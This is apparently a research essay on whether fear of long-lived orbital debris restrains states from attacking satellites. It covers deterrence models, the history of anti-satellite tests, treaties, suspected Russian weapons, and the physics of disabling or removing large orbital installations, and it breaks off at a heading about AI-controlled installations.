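An attack may be less likely to succeed because the rival launches spare satellites or destroys the attacker's weapons first. Analysts call a crisis first-strike stable when neither leader thinks the balance of forces is pressuring the other to strike first. *Deterrence and first-strike stability in space* (Morgan, 2010) applies this idea, originally developed for nuclear weapons, to satellites. Morgan argues that stability in space may be eroding because US forces gain so much from satellites and more countries are acquiring the means to attack them. Morgan recommends ensuring that attackers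 gain less and lose more, since a war in space would hurt the United States even if it won.

Debris would do little to restrain an attacker in a crisis if its weapons were easy to destroy. RAND researchers warned that anti-satellite weapons kept in orbit could create "use or lose" incentives in a crisis, according to Breaking Defense's *Norms plus counterspace weapons* (2023). Each side would have reason to fire its weapons before the other could destroy them.

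When deterrence failed without leading to total destruction, Triezenberg and colleagues saw three patterns in the timing of attacks. In the first, attacks came two or more years before fighting on the ground. In the second, they came just before that fighting or as it began, and were mainly against the opponent's weapons. In the third, they came well into the war, to take away the opponent's support from space. The team could not reliably say which conditions led to which pattern, partly because the model was so complex.

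### Gains, losses and risk

The inequalities assume that attackers weigh gains and losses equally, but people generally don't. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory in psychology, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Goirigolzarri reports that when Triezenberg added prospect theory to an earlier version of the RAND model, how a state viewed its gains and losses markedly affected whether deterrence worked.

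If a strike has an even chance of making a difference worth 100, an attacker that simply weighed expected values would accept harm from debris of up to 50. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. Under their formula, without its adjustment for how people judge probabilities, an attacker would accept only about 28 if it saw the 100 as a gain, but just over 51 if it saw the 100 as a loss to be avoided. Debris should therefore restrain a state seizing an opportunity much more than one trying to prevent a disaster.

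### Does shared vulnerability keep the peace?

Optimists expect states to avoid filling low orbit with debris if they all depend on it. Crowell and Bresnick (2023) observe in *Defending the Ultimate High Ground* that the United States and China both now rely on satellites for economic, scientific and military purposes. Whitman Cobb, a professor at a US Air Force school of strategy, argues that commercial space companies add military, economic and diplomatic restraints on open conflict.

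The most detailed support comes from a 2025 study for CNA, a US research organisation, in which Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi examined whether the United States could deter Chinese attacks in space. They reviewed ten factors, drawing on theories of deterrence and on Chinese military writing, and found that only two were likely to help, the overall military balance and China's growing dependence on space. They conclude that the United States probably can't prevent every attack, since reversible ones have already happened, but may be able to prevent those that make debris or kill people. They think deterrence of debris-making attacks might come to resemble mutually assured destruction, with each side holding back because of the harm both would suffer.

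The comparison with nuclear war is loose. A nuclear exchange could destroy both countries within hours. Even the debris from a shattered 500-tonne structure would initially disable only about 5% of a large satellite fleet each year, and the debris from an ordinary satellite about 0.1%. A war in which each side destroyed dozens of satellites would come closer to the nuclear case, but either side could fire the first shot without believing it would lead to such a war.

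Dalal and colleagues argue more narrowly that debris makes an arms race in destructive weapons less likely, especially among countries that would need more tests to build a reliable weapon, because each test adds to the harm debris will cause later. But debris doesn't stop states from developing lasers, jammers or cyberweapons. And a state with a proven weapon could use it in a war without testing it again.

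Debris could also make a crisis more dangerous. If a fragment disabled a geostationary early-warning satellite, its owner might mistake the failure for a cyberattack meant to hide a nuclear strike. US tracking might not reveal the collision, because a 3-gram particle hitting a one-tonne satellite at 0.5 km/s would shift it by at most about 385 metres in a day, and tracking at that altitude is uncertain by about a kilometre. Finding the real cause could take hours or days, and a government that feared an imminent attack might not wait. The danger is smaller in low orbit, where radar and lasers can examine a failed satellite much more easily. Strikes there would seldom send fragments up to geostationary orbit, so the risk of such a mistake gives most attackers little extra reason for restraint.

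### Objections to the optimistic view

Critics doubt that the vulnerability is shared. An essay published by Dauntless Space argues that US adversaries depend less on satellites, so the United States has to threaten them with equivalent harm elsewhere. Pollpeter and colleagues report that Chinese military researchers regard US reliance on space as a weakness, and that China may think an attack is worth the risk. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese forces would be close to home and could fall back on ground-based systems, while US forces would be far from theirs.

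Optimists can answer that China's dependence on satellites is growing, so it would bear more of the harm from debris. Debris would also be a weak weapon for states that depend very little on satellites. To disable 5% of a 10,000-satellite fleet in a year, an attacker would have to shatter about 50 three-tonne satellites near 550 km, and probably more, because the debris clouds thin out within months. These arguments apply better to China than to a state such as North Korea, which has little in orbit to lose and could still fire at a few valuable satellites without caring about the debris.

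A government that expects to lose a war, or its hold on power, faces an L so large that no plausible amount of debris will outweigh it. If it can't destroy a constellation by shooting down satellites one at a time, it might consider detonating a nuclear weapon in orbit, one of three scenarios in an Atlantic Council report on deterring Russia. The report recommends relying more on resilience and active defence than on threats of punishment.

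Even a desperate government would probably prefer a weapon that didn't damage its own satellites, if it had one that worked. In a Center for Strategic and International Studies wargame of a conflict over Taiwan, the players treated space as a relative sanctuary and used only weapons there that left no debris. But the players didn't risk losing power or their lives, as desperate leaders might, and a preference for such weapons wouldn't restrain a government when only a weapon that creates debris would work.

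The third objection is that rapid relaunch makes the question less important. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Proliferate, Don't Obliterate*, argue that the ability to launch satellites at short notice reduces the value of anti-satellite weapons. If the victim can replace a satellite within days, destroying it achieves little, so p falls. This is deterrence by denial, and it works whether or not the attacker fears debris. But if the attacker can also relaunch quickly, it suffers less from its own debris, so sD falls too and debris restrains it less.

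Replacing lost satellites by rapid launch may not work in wartime. General William Shelton, then head of US Air Force Space Command, argued that keeping spares in orbit made more sense than launching them in a crisis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not So Responsive*. Launches have become much cheaper and more frequent since then, but the US programme for launching at short notice has flown only about once every two years since 2021, according to CSIS's *Tactically Responsive Space*. An enemy could also bomb the launch sites, though Pollpeter and colleagues note that attacking another country's territory may escalate a conflict more than attacking its satellites.

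Mass production avoids some of these problems because a large constellation has spare capacity in orbit before a war begins. Starlink has the most to lose from debris but is also best able to absorb the losses. Debris may therefore restrain the United States less than its number of satellites suggests.

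## Has the fear of debris restrained states so far?

Fear of debris has changed how states test weapons against satellites, but nobody has shown that it ever stopped an attack. No state has destroyed another's satellite. Fear of debris could explain this, but so could fear of nuclear war or retaliation, the value states placed on each other's reconnaissance satellites, or jammers that made destroying satellites unnecessary.

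### The Cold War

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation damaged at least six satellites, four of them American. *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age* (Harrison, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the test destroyed up to a third of all satellites then in orbit. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had each lost at least one satellite, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in space.

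The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in space, is the best Cold War example of states giving up a kind of test that damaged their own satellites. But the treaty also banned tests in the atmosphere, and the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon writes in The Space Review's *Space and nuclear deterrence* that public alarm about fallout did much to bring it about. The tests also damaged satellites through radiation, not debris.

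James Clay Moltz gives harm to the space environment a larger role, arguing that the superpowers limited their weapons to keep space usable. According to Whitman Cobb's *The Many Restraints of Commercial Space*, Moltz says both sides realised within a few years of the start of the space race that open fighting in orbit would leave dangerous debris and radiation. Moltz acknowledges that leaders sometimes forgot this and had to learn it again.

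The timing fits poorly with the part of this theory about debris. Krepon notes that few people appreciated the danger of debris during the Cold War, because there had been few destructive tests. The Soviet Union kept exploding weapons beside target satellites until 1982. American and Soviet officials began talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons in June 1978, the same month Kessler and Cour-Palais published their paper on collision cascades, so the paper can't have prompted the talks.

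In 1985 the US Air Force destroyed the satellite Solwind over the objections of NASA scientists. A piece of the debris passed within a mile of the new International Space Station 14 years later, according to Krepon. In December 1985 Congress banned further tests against satellites, but the ban would end if the Soviet Union tested again. Debris from an American test would do the same harm whether or not the Soviets tested, so this condition suggests that Congress mainly wanted to avoid an arms race.

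Harrison and colleagues report that the Soviet Union also agreed to stop, and that no state ran another debris-producing test until 2007. (They leave out a US missile-defence experiment in 1986, which made two spacecraft collide at about 220 km, where the debris soon fell.)

Whitman Cobb concludes that fear of debris probably did little to restrain the superpowers. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a largely space-based missile defence, arose partly from concern that the United States might have to attack Soviet satellites in a war. Whitman Cobb thinks the programme's failure and the limits set by Congress may explain the peace in orbit better than fear of debris does. But plans for an attack are weak evidence of what a president would do, and Reagan never had to decide whether to carry one out.

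### Tests since 2007

China ended the pause in January 2007 by destroying Fengyun-1C at about 860 km. Harrison and colleagues interpret the test as a signal that the balance of power in space was changing. China could have sent that signal with a test at a much lower altitude, and it had its own satellites in low orbits. Whoever approved the test either gave the debris little weight or didn't foresee how much there would be.

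Every state that has destroyed a satellite since then has done so at a lower altitude. The United States hit USA-193 at about 250 km, although that satellite was already falling. India had more choice over the altitude because it launched Microsat-R as a target. It destroyed the satellite below 300 km and assured other countries that no lasting debris would result.

India's choice of a low altitude for its 2019 anti-satellite test is some of the best evidence that governments care about debris. Destroying one's own satellite is about as provocative below 300 km as at 860 km, the altitude of China's 2007 test, so fear of retaliation or nuclear war can't explain the choice. But concern about debris didn't stop India from running the test, probably to show China that it could answer an attack on its satellites. India also gave up very little by choosing a low altitude, because it supplied the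 target, whereas an attacker in a war has to hit a satellite where it flies.

Russia is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that fear of debris restrains states. In 2021 it destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408 at 480 km while two of its own cosmonauts were in orbit nearby. An estimated 50 or more working Russian satellites, about half of them military, flew at altitudes that the debris crossed. Russia's military may not have consulted the civilian space agency, in which case the people who chose to fire were not the ones responsible for the cosmonauts.

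Russia and China accepted only a small expected loss, because tracked debris from one such test has perhaps a 2% chance of destroying a satellite in a large constellation. Their tests therefore don't show that they would accept the loss of hundreds of satellites. But they would also have given up little to avoid creating the debris. They could have aimed to miss, struck at a lower altitude, or fired at a missile instead.

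China appears to have taken this course since 2007. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the type of missile that hit Fengyun-1C has also made intercepts at about 250 km. A source cited in ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) said public tracking found no new shrapnel from China's weapon test in orbit in October 2026.

The weapon may still create debris when it hits a target. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, quote a Reuters source who described it as part of a system for attacking satellites with a missile or projectile. They compare the test with one in 2020 in which, according to the United States, a Russian satellite fired a projectile without hitting anything. A state can avoid creating debris in tests while preparing to create it in a war.

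The United States has been the most explicit about its motives. In 2015 General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, said of attacks on satellites, "Whatever you do, don't create debris." On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit, which no US official had acknowledged before. Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* suggests that they are probably jammers or similar devices, because US policy for several years has been to avoid attacks that make debris. Meink didn't describe the weapons, so this is an inference from the policy, and a government can drop a policy in a war.

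### Pledges and the UN vote

In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a US-led resolution calling on every state to make the commitment. By the end of 2023 at least 37 states had made such pledges, including all the members of the European Union.

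Of the four states that had destroyed their own satellites with such weapons, only the United States voted in favour. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Most of the states that voted in favour had no such weapon to test, so they gave up very little.

States that voted against the resolution may still care about debris. Since 2002, China and Russia have promoted a broader treaty that would ban weapons in space and the use of force against satellites. The United States objects that their draft has no means of verification and would let states keep developing ground-based missiles that can hit satellites. Each side has proposed rules that would constrain its rivals more than itself.

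The same disagreement continued at UN talks in July 2026, though the Federation of American Scientists describes the exchanges as somewhat more constructive than before. Some states wanted a ban on destructive tests, possibly a legally binding one. Others thought this too narrow because it would not cover the development and use of weapons, or weapons based in space. Missile defence makes agreement harder because governments fear that limits on anti-satellite weapons would extend to missile interceptors.

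The federation argued in August 2026 that states could give up destructive tests because the tests have little military value. Rivals already know about each other's interceptors, and states can check that the weapons work by firing at missiles or running simulations. The federation added that the United States would almost certainly not have made its pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in a war.

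If that is right, the pledge is weak evidence that debris would restrain the United States in wartime, because the country gave up tests it didn't need, kept the interceptors, and made no promise about using them.

### The suspected Russian weapons

Two weapons that Russia may be developing would harm far more satellites than a single missile would. In early 2024, US officials said Russia was working on an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage nearby satellites at once and others over the following months, as the Starfish Prime test did. Radiation would cause the damage, but the dead satellites would add to the risk of collisions.

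On 23 November 2026 German news organisations reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) says that, according to the reports, Russia had assembled the satellite several years earlier. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded. German officials said they took them seriously but wouldn't confirm them. In June the head of Germany's Space Command had spoken only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on such a device.

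Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which Russia is a party. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, told Cook that using one would probably destroy Russia's own satellite constellations and those of partners such as China.

The evidence for the other weapon is weaker. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspected Russia of developing a weapon that would flood Starlink's orbits with hundreds of thousands of dense, millimetre-sized pellets. The findings didn't cover whether Russia had tested the system or when it might be ready. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told the agency that she didn't believe it, while the head of the Canadian military's space division called such a weapon "not implausible".

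A rough calculation shows why analysts doubt that Russia could control the effects. Suppose that Russia released 300,000 steel pellets, each 3 mm across, in the 30 km band around 550 km. With about 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometre and the same satellite area and speed as before, the number of hits would be:

300,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ per km³ × 10 km/s × 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ km² × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ≈ 700 a year.

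The band holds about 3,600 satellites. If a quarter of the hits struck satellite bodies, the 300,000 pellets would at first disable about 5% of the satellites a year, which is too slow to decide a battle. But that many pellets would weigh only about 33 kg. A tonne of pellets would hit each satellite about six times a year and could disable most of the satellites in the band within months. Air drag would bring the pellets down past the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station within about a year.

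If the reports are accurate, some Russian planners are willing at least to prepare for indiscriminate harm. Russia's leaders still may not order such an attack. A government may build a weapon to threaten others with it, and a threat to wreck low orbit could be useful to a state that depends on satellites less than its rivals do. Whitman Cobb suggests that Russia may want the nuclear weapon because it has failed to disable Starlink by other means. In that case, the large number of satellites would have protected Starlink from ordinary attacks but also given Russia a reason to develop a more destructive weapon.

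### Other reasons not to attack

Harrison and colleagues attribute the peace in orbit during the Cold War to fear of nuclear escalation. About 70% of the satellites launched from 1957 to 1990 were military, and most military space systems were designed to support nuclear forces, so an attack on them would have looked like the start of a nuclear war. Krepon also thinks the link to nuclear forces was important, but doubts that it explains everything, because the superpowers tested nuclear weapons constantly and anti-satellite weapons only rarely.

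The nuclear explanation fits the Cold War better than the debris explanation does, since few people at the time had noticed the danger of debris. It works less well now that armies use satellites in conventional wars to guide bombs and relay orders. Harrison and colleagues doubt that nuclear deterrence still protects satellites used this way.

Conventional retaliation could still deter an attack. Sensors can detect the launch of a direct-ascent missile, so the attacker could hardly deny responsibility, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that the victim would treat the strike as a clear use of force. Jamming is easier to deny and to reverse. It is hard to tell how much the fear of debris restrains states, because the weapon that makes the most debris is also the easiest to trace and among the most likely to provoke a response.

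The treaties of the period reflect the value of mutual surveillance more clearly than any fear of debris. Reconnaissance satellites let each superpower count the other's missiles, which eased suspicion and made arms control possible. In a 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of interference with missile-warning systems. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed not to interfere with each other's means of verification, including reconnaissance satellites. These rules covered jamming as well as missile attacks. Jamming creates no debris, so the negotiators were evidently protecting what the satellites did.

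Whitman Cobb places more weight on commerce. Many countries use the same commercial satellites and navigation signals, so an attack on one country's systems would cause losses across the world economy, including the attacker's. Whitman Cobb calls this "mutually assured disruption". It can't explain why states held back during much of the Cold War, when only 4% of the satellites launched were commercial, compared with more than 36% between 1991 and 2016. Today, the fear of disruption also isn't clearly separate from the fear of debris, because the loss of commercial satellites is a large part of the harm that debris would do.

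States also have less need to destroy satellites when they can jam them cheaply. Harrison and colleagues cite at least five documented cases of hostile jamming of commercial satellite links in Iraq, and a general's estimate that in 2015 the US military was accidentally jamming its own communications satellites 23 times a month. Krepon suggests that the abundance of such methods, along with missiles built for other purposes, reduced the demand for dedicated anti-satellite weapons. Debris may be one reason states prefer jamming, but jamming would be attractive even if destroying a satellite left no fragments.

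### Debris and the law of self-defence

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and no treaty specifically bans shooting down a satellite. A state that attacked one would normally have to justify the attack as self-defence. *Self-defence in outer space* (O'Meara, 2025) examines the two conditions that such a claim must meet.

The condition of necessity allows force only when nothing milder would stop the attack, and only against military targets connected with it. That makes it hard to justify destroying a satellite that also serves civilians or other countries. Proportionality limits the total force used and takes into account harm to civilians and to states outside the conflict. Since debris endangers everyone's satellites, in O'Meara's view proportionality arguably rules out most kinetic anti-satellite weapons, and perhaps all. If a state could defend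 itself by hitting a target on the ground instead, such as a remote control station, it would have to do so.

O'Meara makes an exception for extreme cases in which the state's survival is at stake. The law would therefore not restrain governments in the cases where they would be least inclined to worry about debris.

O'Meara thinks that defensive acts which create debris should always count as an unwarranted escalation. The argument is strongest for high orbits, because debris from a low strike soon falls. A test based on the amount of harm should therefore treat low and high strikes differently. No court or government has yet had to apply these rules to a real attack on a satellite. Russia warned in 2022 that commercial satellites used for military purposes could become legitimate targets.

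### What the absence of attacks can prove

The absence of attacks is evidence of restraint only when a state had both a reason and the means to attack. Iraq had good reason to attack US satellites in 1991 and 2003 but no weapon that could reach them. The superpowers had the weapons but never fought each other directly.

The war in Ukraine comes closest to a test. Ukraine's forces have relied on Starlink since 2022, and Russia has shown that it can destroy a satellite at 480 km. No source reports that it has fired at a Starlink satellite. Russia may be worried about debris, or it may fear the American response. It may also see no point in attacking, even if the attacks left no debris, because shooting down 100 satellites would remove less than 1% of the constellation.

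Simple statistics show how little can be learned from so few cases. If the chance of an attack on each of n independent occasions is p, the chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the war in Ukraine counts as one occasion, p could be as high as 95%. If each of the war's five years counts separately, p could still be as high as 45%. Counting all 63 years since 1963 lowers the upper limit to about 5% a year, but in most of those years no government had any reason to attack. Even a low figure would show only that attacks are rare, not that debris is the reason.

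Whitman Cobb compares people who write about war in space with air power theorists between the world wars. Those theorists had a little experience from the First World War and plausible ideas about how bombing would quickly win the next war, but the Second World War proved them wrong. Theories about debris are based on even less experience.

Better evidence could come from the choices states make in a future war. If debris restrains attackers, they should be more willing to destroy satellites at 250 km than equally valuable ones at 850 km, and even more willing when their own satellites fly elsewhere. Fear of retaliation alone would not produce this pattern. Government archives could also help if they showed that debris led leaders to reject a strike they otherwise wanted. For now, India's choice of altitude and China's switch to tests that leave no lasting debris support the modest claim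 that governments avoid debris when they give up little by doing so.

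## Can a target in orbit be destroyed without leaving long-lived debris?

Debris restrains an attacker only if the attacker has no cleaner way to succeed. Cleaner methods exist for targets that are at low altitude, small or no longer working, but nobody has demonstrated one against a large, high-altitude installation that manoeuvres to protect itself. Jamming and cyberattacks don't directly create debris, so an attacker would probably try them before any physical method.

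### Striking at low altitude

Debris from a strike below about 300 km mostly falls within months, as the intercepts of USA-193 and Microsat-R showed. This holds for large targets too. If a 500-tonne structure were shattered at 300 km, its fragments would endanger everything near that altitude at first, but most would fall within months.

But the attacker doesn't choose the target's altitude, and few operators would keep a large installation at 300 km, because it would constantly need fuel to overcome drag. At 550 km, where orbital data centres are more likely to fly, fragments heavy enough to shatter a satellite stay in orbit for four or five years.

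An installation that can manoeuvre could also climb to a higher orbit. Going from 550 to 800 km requires a speed change of only about 130 metres per second. An electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 15 km/s could do this with propellant amounting to less than 1% of the installation's mass. At 800 km, the same heavy fragments would stay in orbit for about 200 years.

The climb would probably take weeks or months because electric thrusters push weakly. The Aerospace Corporation (2020) lists slow manoeuvring among the basic physical limits on fighting in space. An attacker that saw the installation climbing would therefore have time to react, and a reason to strike early, because debris would last longer at higher altitudes.

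### The direction of the impact

A weapon that meets a satellite head-on slows the wreckage, which then sinks towards the atmosphere. Suppose that a 50 kg weapon hits a 3,000 kg satellite head-on at 10 km/s and that the wreckage absorbs all the weapon's momentum. The average slowdown is

50 kg × 10,000 m/s ÷ 3,050 kg ≈ 160 m/s.

For a target at an altitude of 550 km, that would lower the far side of the average fragment's orbit by more than 550 km, so the fragment would come down within one orbit.

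The breakup throws fragments in every direction, often changing their velocity by 100 metres per second or more. Some end up travelling faster than the satellite did, so they rise higher on the far side of their orbits. They still return to the height of the strike on every orbit, and air resistance there gradually shrinks their orbits. A few pieces from India's test at about 275 km therefore lasted three years, but none will last for decades.

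In real impacts, the weapon also transfers much less of its momentum to the target than this calculation assumes. The same method predicts that the weapon China used in 2007 changed the average speed of the Fengyun-1C wreckage by about 4 km/s. If the weapon came from the front or from below, that change would have brought nearly all of the wreckage down promptly, but thousands of pieces stayed in orbit. The weapon's own fragments probably carried away much of its momentum.

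The direction of impact hardly matters for a large target, even in theory. By NASA's energy threshold, a 400 kg weapon is just heavy enough to shatter a 500-tonne structure. It would slow the wreckage by only 8 metres per second on average, and nearly half the fragments would gain speed.

### Disabling the target without shattering it

An attacker could instead try to disable the target without breaking it up. Global Security Review's *Anti-Satellite Capabilities and American Options for Strategic Deterrence in Outer Space*, an opinion essay, lists directed-energy, electromagnetic and radiofrequency weapons among those that leave no debris field. It adds that victims find such attacks hard to trace, which makes the attacks harder to deter.

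A large installation would be a difficult target for these weapons. A laser can blind a reconnaissance satellite by dazzling its camera, but a data centre does not need a camera to work. The attacker would have to damage enough of its electronics, power supply or cooling to stop it, and a large installation would probably have many separate units of each.

The task is even harder at higher altitudes because the intensity of a spreading beam falls with the square of the distance. A beam from the ground would be about 4,000 times weaker in geostationary orbit than at 550 km. A target can't evade the beam for long, but it could turn a less vulnerable side towards the source.

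The attacker might also not know whether it had succeeded, because an installation that stops transmitting may have stopped working entirely or may only have lost its radio.

A cruder option is to hit the target with a projectile too light to shatter the whole structure. This would make far less debris than a complete breakup, but a 50 kg projectile could still release more large fragments than radars catalogued from Cosmos 1408.

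A nuclear explosion could disable satellites without shattering them, but the result would be anything but clean. The Space Force Journal expects an effective detonation to kill nearly every satellite in low Earth orbit within a week. It would leave between 10,000 and more than a million derelicts, which would then collide in a cascade. (The higher figure only makes sense for constellations that nobody has launched yet, since about 17,000 satellites work today.)

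### What a disabled installation leaves behind

Sorge and Henning (2024), in *Space Sustainability in the Context of Congested and Contested Space*, describe a satellite as "essentially a set of debris waiting to be released". Disabling a satellite only postpones the debris unless the wreck falls out of orbit or someone removes it before a collision. In Lewis's 2026 model, dodging prevents 99% of a working satellite's collisions, so a satellite that loses control becomes 100 times as likely to collide.

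By a rough calculation, a tracked object would hit a dead 500-tonne installation at Starlink's altitude about once every three years. If the installation's mass were spread as thinly as in SpaceX's planned data-centre satellites, it would have an area of about 130,000 square metres and expose perhaps half of that to oncoming objects as it tumbled. The calculation uses the rate just before Russia's 2021 test, when about five tracked objects a year crossed each million square metres at that altitude.

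At 550 km, drag would probably bring such a light structure down within months, before any debris hit it. At 800 km, it would stay up for about 15 years and be hit about five times, or more, because there is more debris at that height.

A compact structure of the same mass would also take about five hits. With 0.01 square metres per kilogram, it would present only 5,000 square metres, but it would stay at 800 km for about 200 years. Its smaller area would reduce the collision rate but also the drag, so it would be exposed for proportionately longer. Each hit would probably do more damage, because more of the structure's mass would lie in the fragment's path.

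Few of these hits would shatter the whole structure, but each would release some fragments. An uncontrolled re-entry would also be dangerous, because parts of a 500-tonne object could reach the ground.

If the installation is a constellation, disabling it could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. Sorge and Henning expect that disabling so many satellites would increase the risk of collisions, though more slowly than destroying them would. How long the risk lasted would again depend on altitude.

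A wreck in one piece is better than a cloud of fragments because only one object has to be removed. There may be time to remove it. The astronomer Aaron Boley, quoted in The Politic's *Earth's Congested Orbit*, doesn't expect a cascade of collisions for decades, but thinks removal is important because large dead satellites and rocket bodies won't come down soon by themselves.

### Capture and towing

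In 2022 China's Shijian-21 spacecraft docked with a dead Chinese satellite and towed it to a graveyard orbit, away from working satellites. Global Security Review describes the mission as a demonstration that China could attack satellites under the pretence of removing debris. The mission showed that one spacecraft can seize and move another without breaking it. But the satellite belonged to China and no longer worked, so no operator tried to steer it away.

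Capture can fail even when the target's owner helps. In September 2025 NASA gave Katalyst Space a $30 million contract to raise the orbit of its Swift telescope, which was sinking because of strong solar activity. Swift had no fittings for another spacecraft to grip, so Katalyst built a craft called LINK with robot arms, and Swift's operators kept turning the telescope to reduce drag and gain time (Smith 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*).

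LINK launched on 3 July 2026. About a week later, a switch failed in the power supply to its reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. Later a thruster valve stopped responding, LINK began to spin, and another power switch failed. In August NASA announced that LINK would not capture or boost Swift (Low, 2026, *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*).

LINK never got as far as trying to grab the telescope, so we learned little from the mission about that step. The craft's arms and electric thrusters worked as expected. Katalyst had built it in less than a year, but a government that needed to seize an installation in a crisis might also have to hurry.

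A target that resists would be much harder to catch. A missile only has to hit its target, while a tug has to match the target's speed and stay beside it. The target could fire its thrusters whenever a tug approached, and keep away until it or the tug ran out of fuel. It could also spin, which might break the tug's robot arm.

Moving a 500-tonne structure would then take a lot of propellant. The figures below assume chemical thrusters with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s and leave out the mass of the tug:

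| Starting orbit | Destination | Change in speed | Propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km | The atmosphere | 140 m/s | 24 tonnes |
| 800 km | The atmosphere | 210 m/s | 36 tonnes |
| Geostationary | Graveyard orbit 300 km higher | 11 m/s | 2 tonnes |
| Geostationary | The atmosphere | 1,490 m/s | 320 tonnes |

The least demanding of these moves resembles what Shijian-21 did, but it would not stop a working installation, whose computers and solar panels would run just as well 300 km higher. Towing is more useful after something else has disabled the target. In principle, the cleanest physical method is to disable an installation and then bring it down in one piece, but nobody has done either to anything so large.

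### The state of debris removal

Debris removal uses much the same technology as capture, and it is still at an early stage. As of 2026, Gopalan and Honnappa report, nobody had removed a piece of debris from orbit. (Shijian-21's target is still up there, in a different orbit.) The missions planned for the next few years each aim at one or a few large objects:

- ADRAS-J2, from the Japanese company Astroscale, is due to capture a spent rocket stage and bring it down, with launch planned for Japan's 2027 fiscal year. Its predecessor inspected the same stage at close range in 2024.
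- Astroscale's ELSA-M will capture dead satellites, but only ones whose builders fitted magnetic docking plates before launch. It is due to launch in the company's 2028 fiscal year.
- ClearSpace-1 will try to capture PROBA-1, a retired European satellite, and bring it down. ESA signed a contract with the German company OHB on 17 November 2026, with launch planned for 2030, according to sorae's *宇宙ゴミ除去ミッション「ClearSpace-1」製造段階へ ESAとOHBが契約、打ち上げは2030年予定* (2026). Aviation Week's *OHB To Lead ESA Space Debris Removal Mission* puts the contract at €102 million.

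None of these missions targets fragments, and no one has ever cleaned up a fragment cloud. Gopalan and Honnappa estimate that each mission costs around $100 million. At that price, removing the 96,000 large fragments from a shattered 500-tonne structure would cost nearly $10 trillion if each fragment needed its own mission.

Lasers might eventually remove small pieces of debris more cheaply by pushing them into lower orbits. Pacific Forum says these "laser brooms" are still in development, and wants the US Space Force to acquire them for both offence and defence. Other countries would have reason to worry, since a laser strong enough to move debris might also damage a satellite.

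Specialists also disagree about what to remove first. According to Sorge and Henning, removing large objects would slow the long-term growth of debris, while removing small ones would reduce the present danger to satellites. If either kind of removal became cheap, debris would restrain attackers less, because they could expect someone to remove the debris they created.

### Proposals for limiting debris in a war

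*Orbital Battlefields* (von Suesskind, 2025), a paper published by King's College London, proposes limits on where and how states may fight in space. These would ban attacks below 2,000 km, in geostationary orbit, in the near-polar orbits that many observation satellites use, and within 250 km of another satellite. Further rules could restrict kinetic weapons while allowing jamming and cyberattacks, and require states to give warning before attacking a foreign satellite.

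These boundaries don't match how debris behaves. The 250 km rule would not contain the debris, because fragments cover that distance in about half a minute. The ban below 2,000 km would rule out strikes at an altitude of 250 km, which leave the shortest-lived debris. Medium Earth orbit, where GPS satellites operate, would be one of the few places where attacks were still allowed, and debris there lasts practically forever.

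The paper also offers five broader schemes:

- The Space Security Pact would be a treaty that set up protected orbital zones and construction standards for satellites, with sanctions or launch bans for violators.
- The Space Registration Regime would record every spacecraft and every fragment over 10 cm in a UN database, so that investigators could trace debris to whoever made it.
- The Space Traffic Network would be a voluntary group of multinational centres that combined tracking data from national systems, recommended pauses in risky manoeuvres, and followed debris after an attack.
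- The Orbital Access Fee would charge satellite operators according to the debris risk they created.
- The Space Preservation Fund would collect money from spacefaring states to pay for debris tracking and for missions to remove large fragments after a conflict.

Von Suesskind considers the pact and the network the most feasible, and recommends starting with the pact's guidelines while building up the fund gradually.

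Most of these measures would be of little use in a crisis. The pact's protected zones would apply in peacetime and after a conflict, but not during one. Sanctions would come too late to influence a government that feared defeat within weeks. The fund depends on quickly launching cheap spacecraft to remove fragments, and no such spacecraft exists. A warning before an attack would give the target time to move or its owner time to strike first, so few attackers would send one.

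The network has similar problems, since members would be expected to share the manoeuvre plans of their military satellites and even give up control of some of them. But one part of it, sharing the orbits of new fragments after an attack, could continue during a war. A state that did this would help others protect their satellites and prevent collisions that might endanger its own. The United States shared such data after Russia's 2021 test, though it might withhold any that would reveal what its sensors can see.

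Measures that states can take alone before a crisis look more practical. Sorge and Henning recommend removing dead objects in peacetime and setting debris limits low enough that orbits could absorb the effects of a conflict. The United States has gone further by adopting what Secure World Foundation describes as "responsible counterspace campaigning", which aims to meet military needs without destroying satellites in ways that leave a lot of debris. That policy needs no agreement with an enemy, but it works only if the United States has another effective weapon against the target.

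## Would debris protect an AI-controlled installation from attack?

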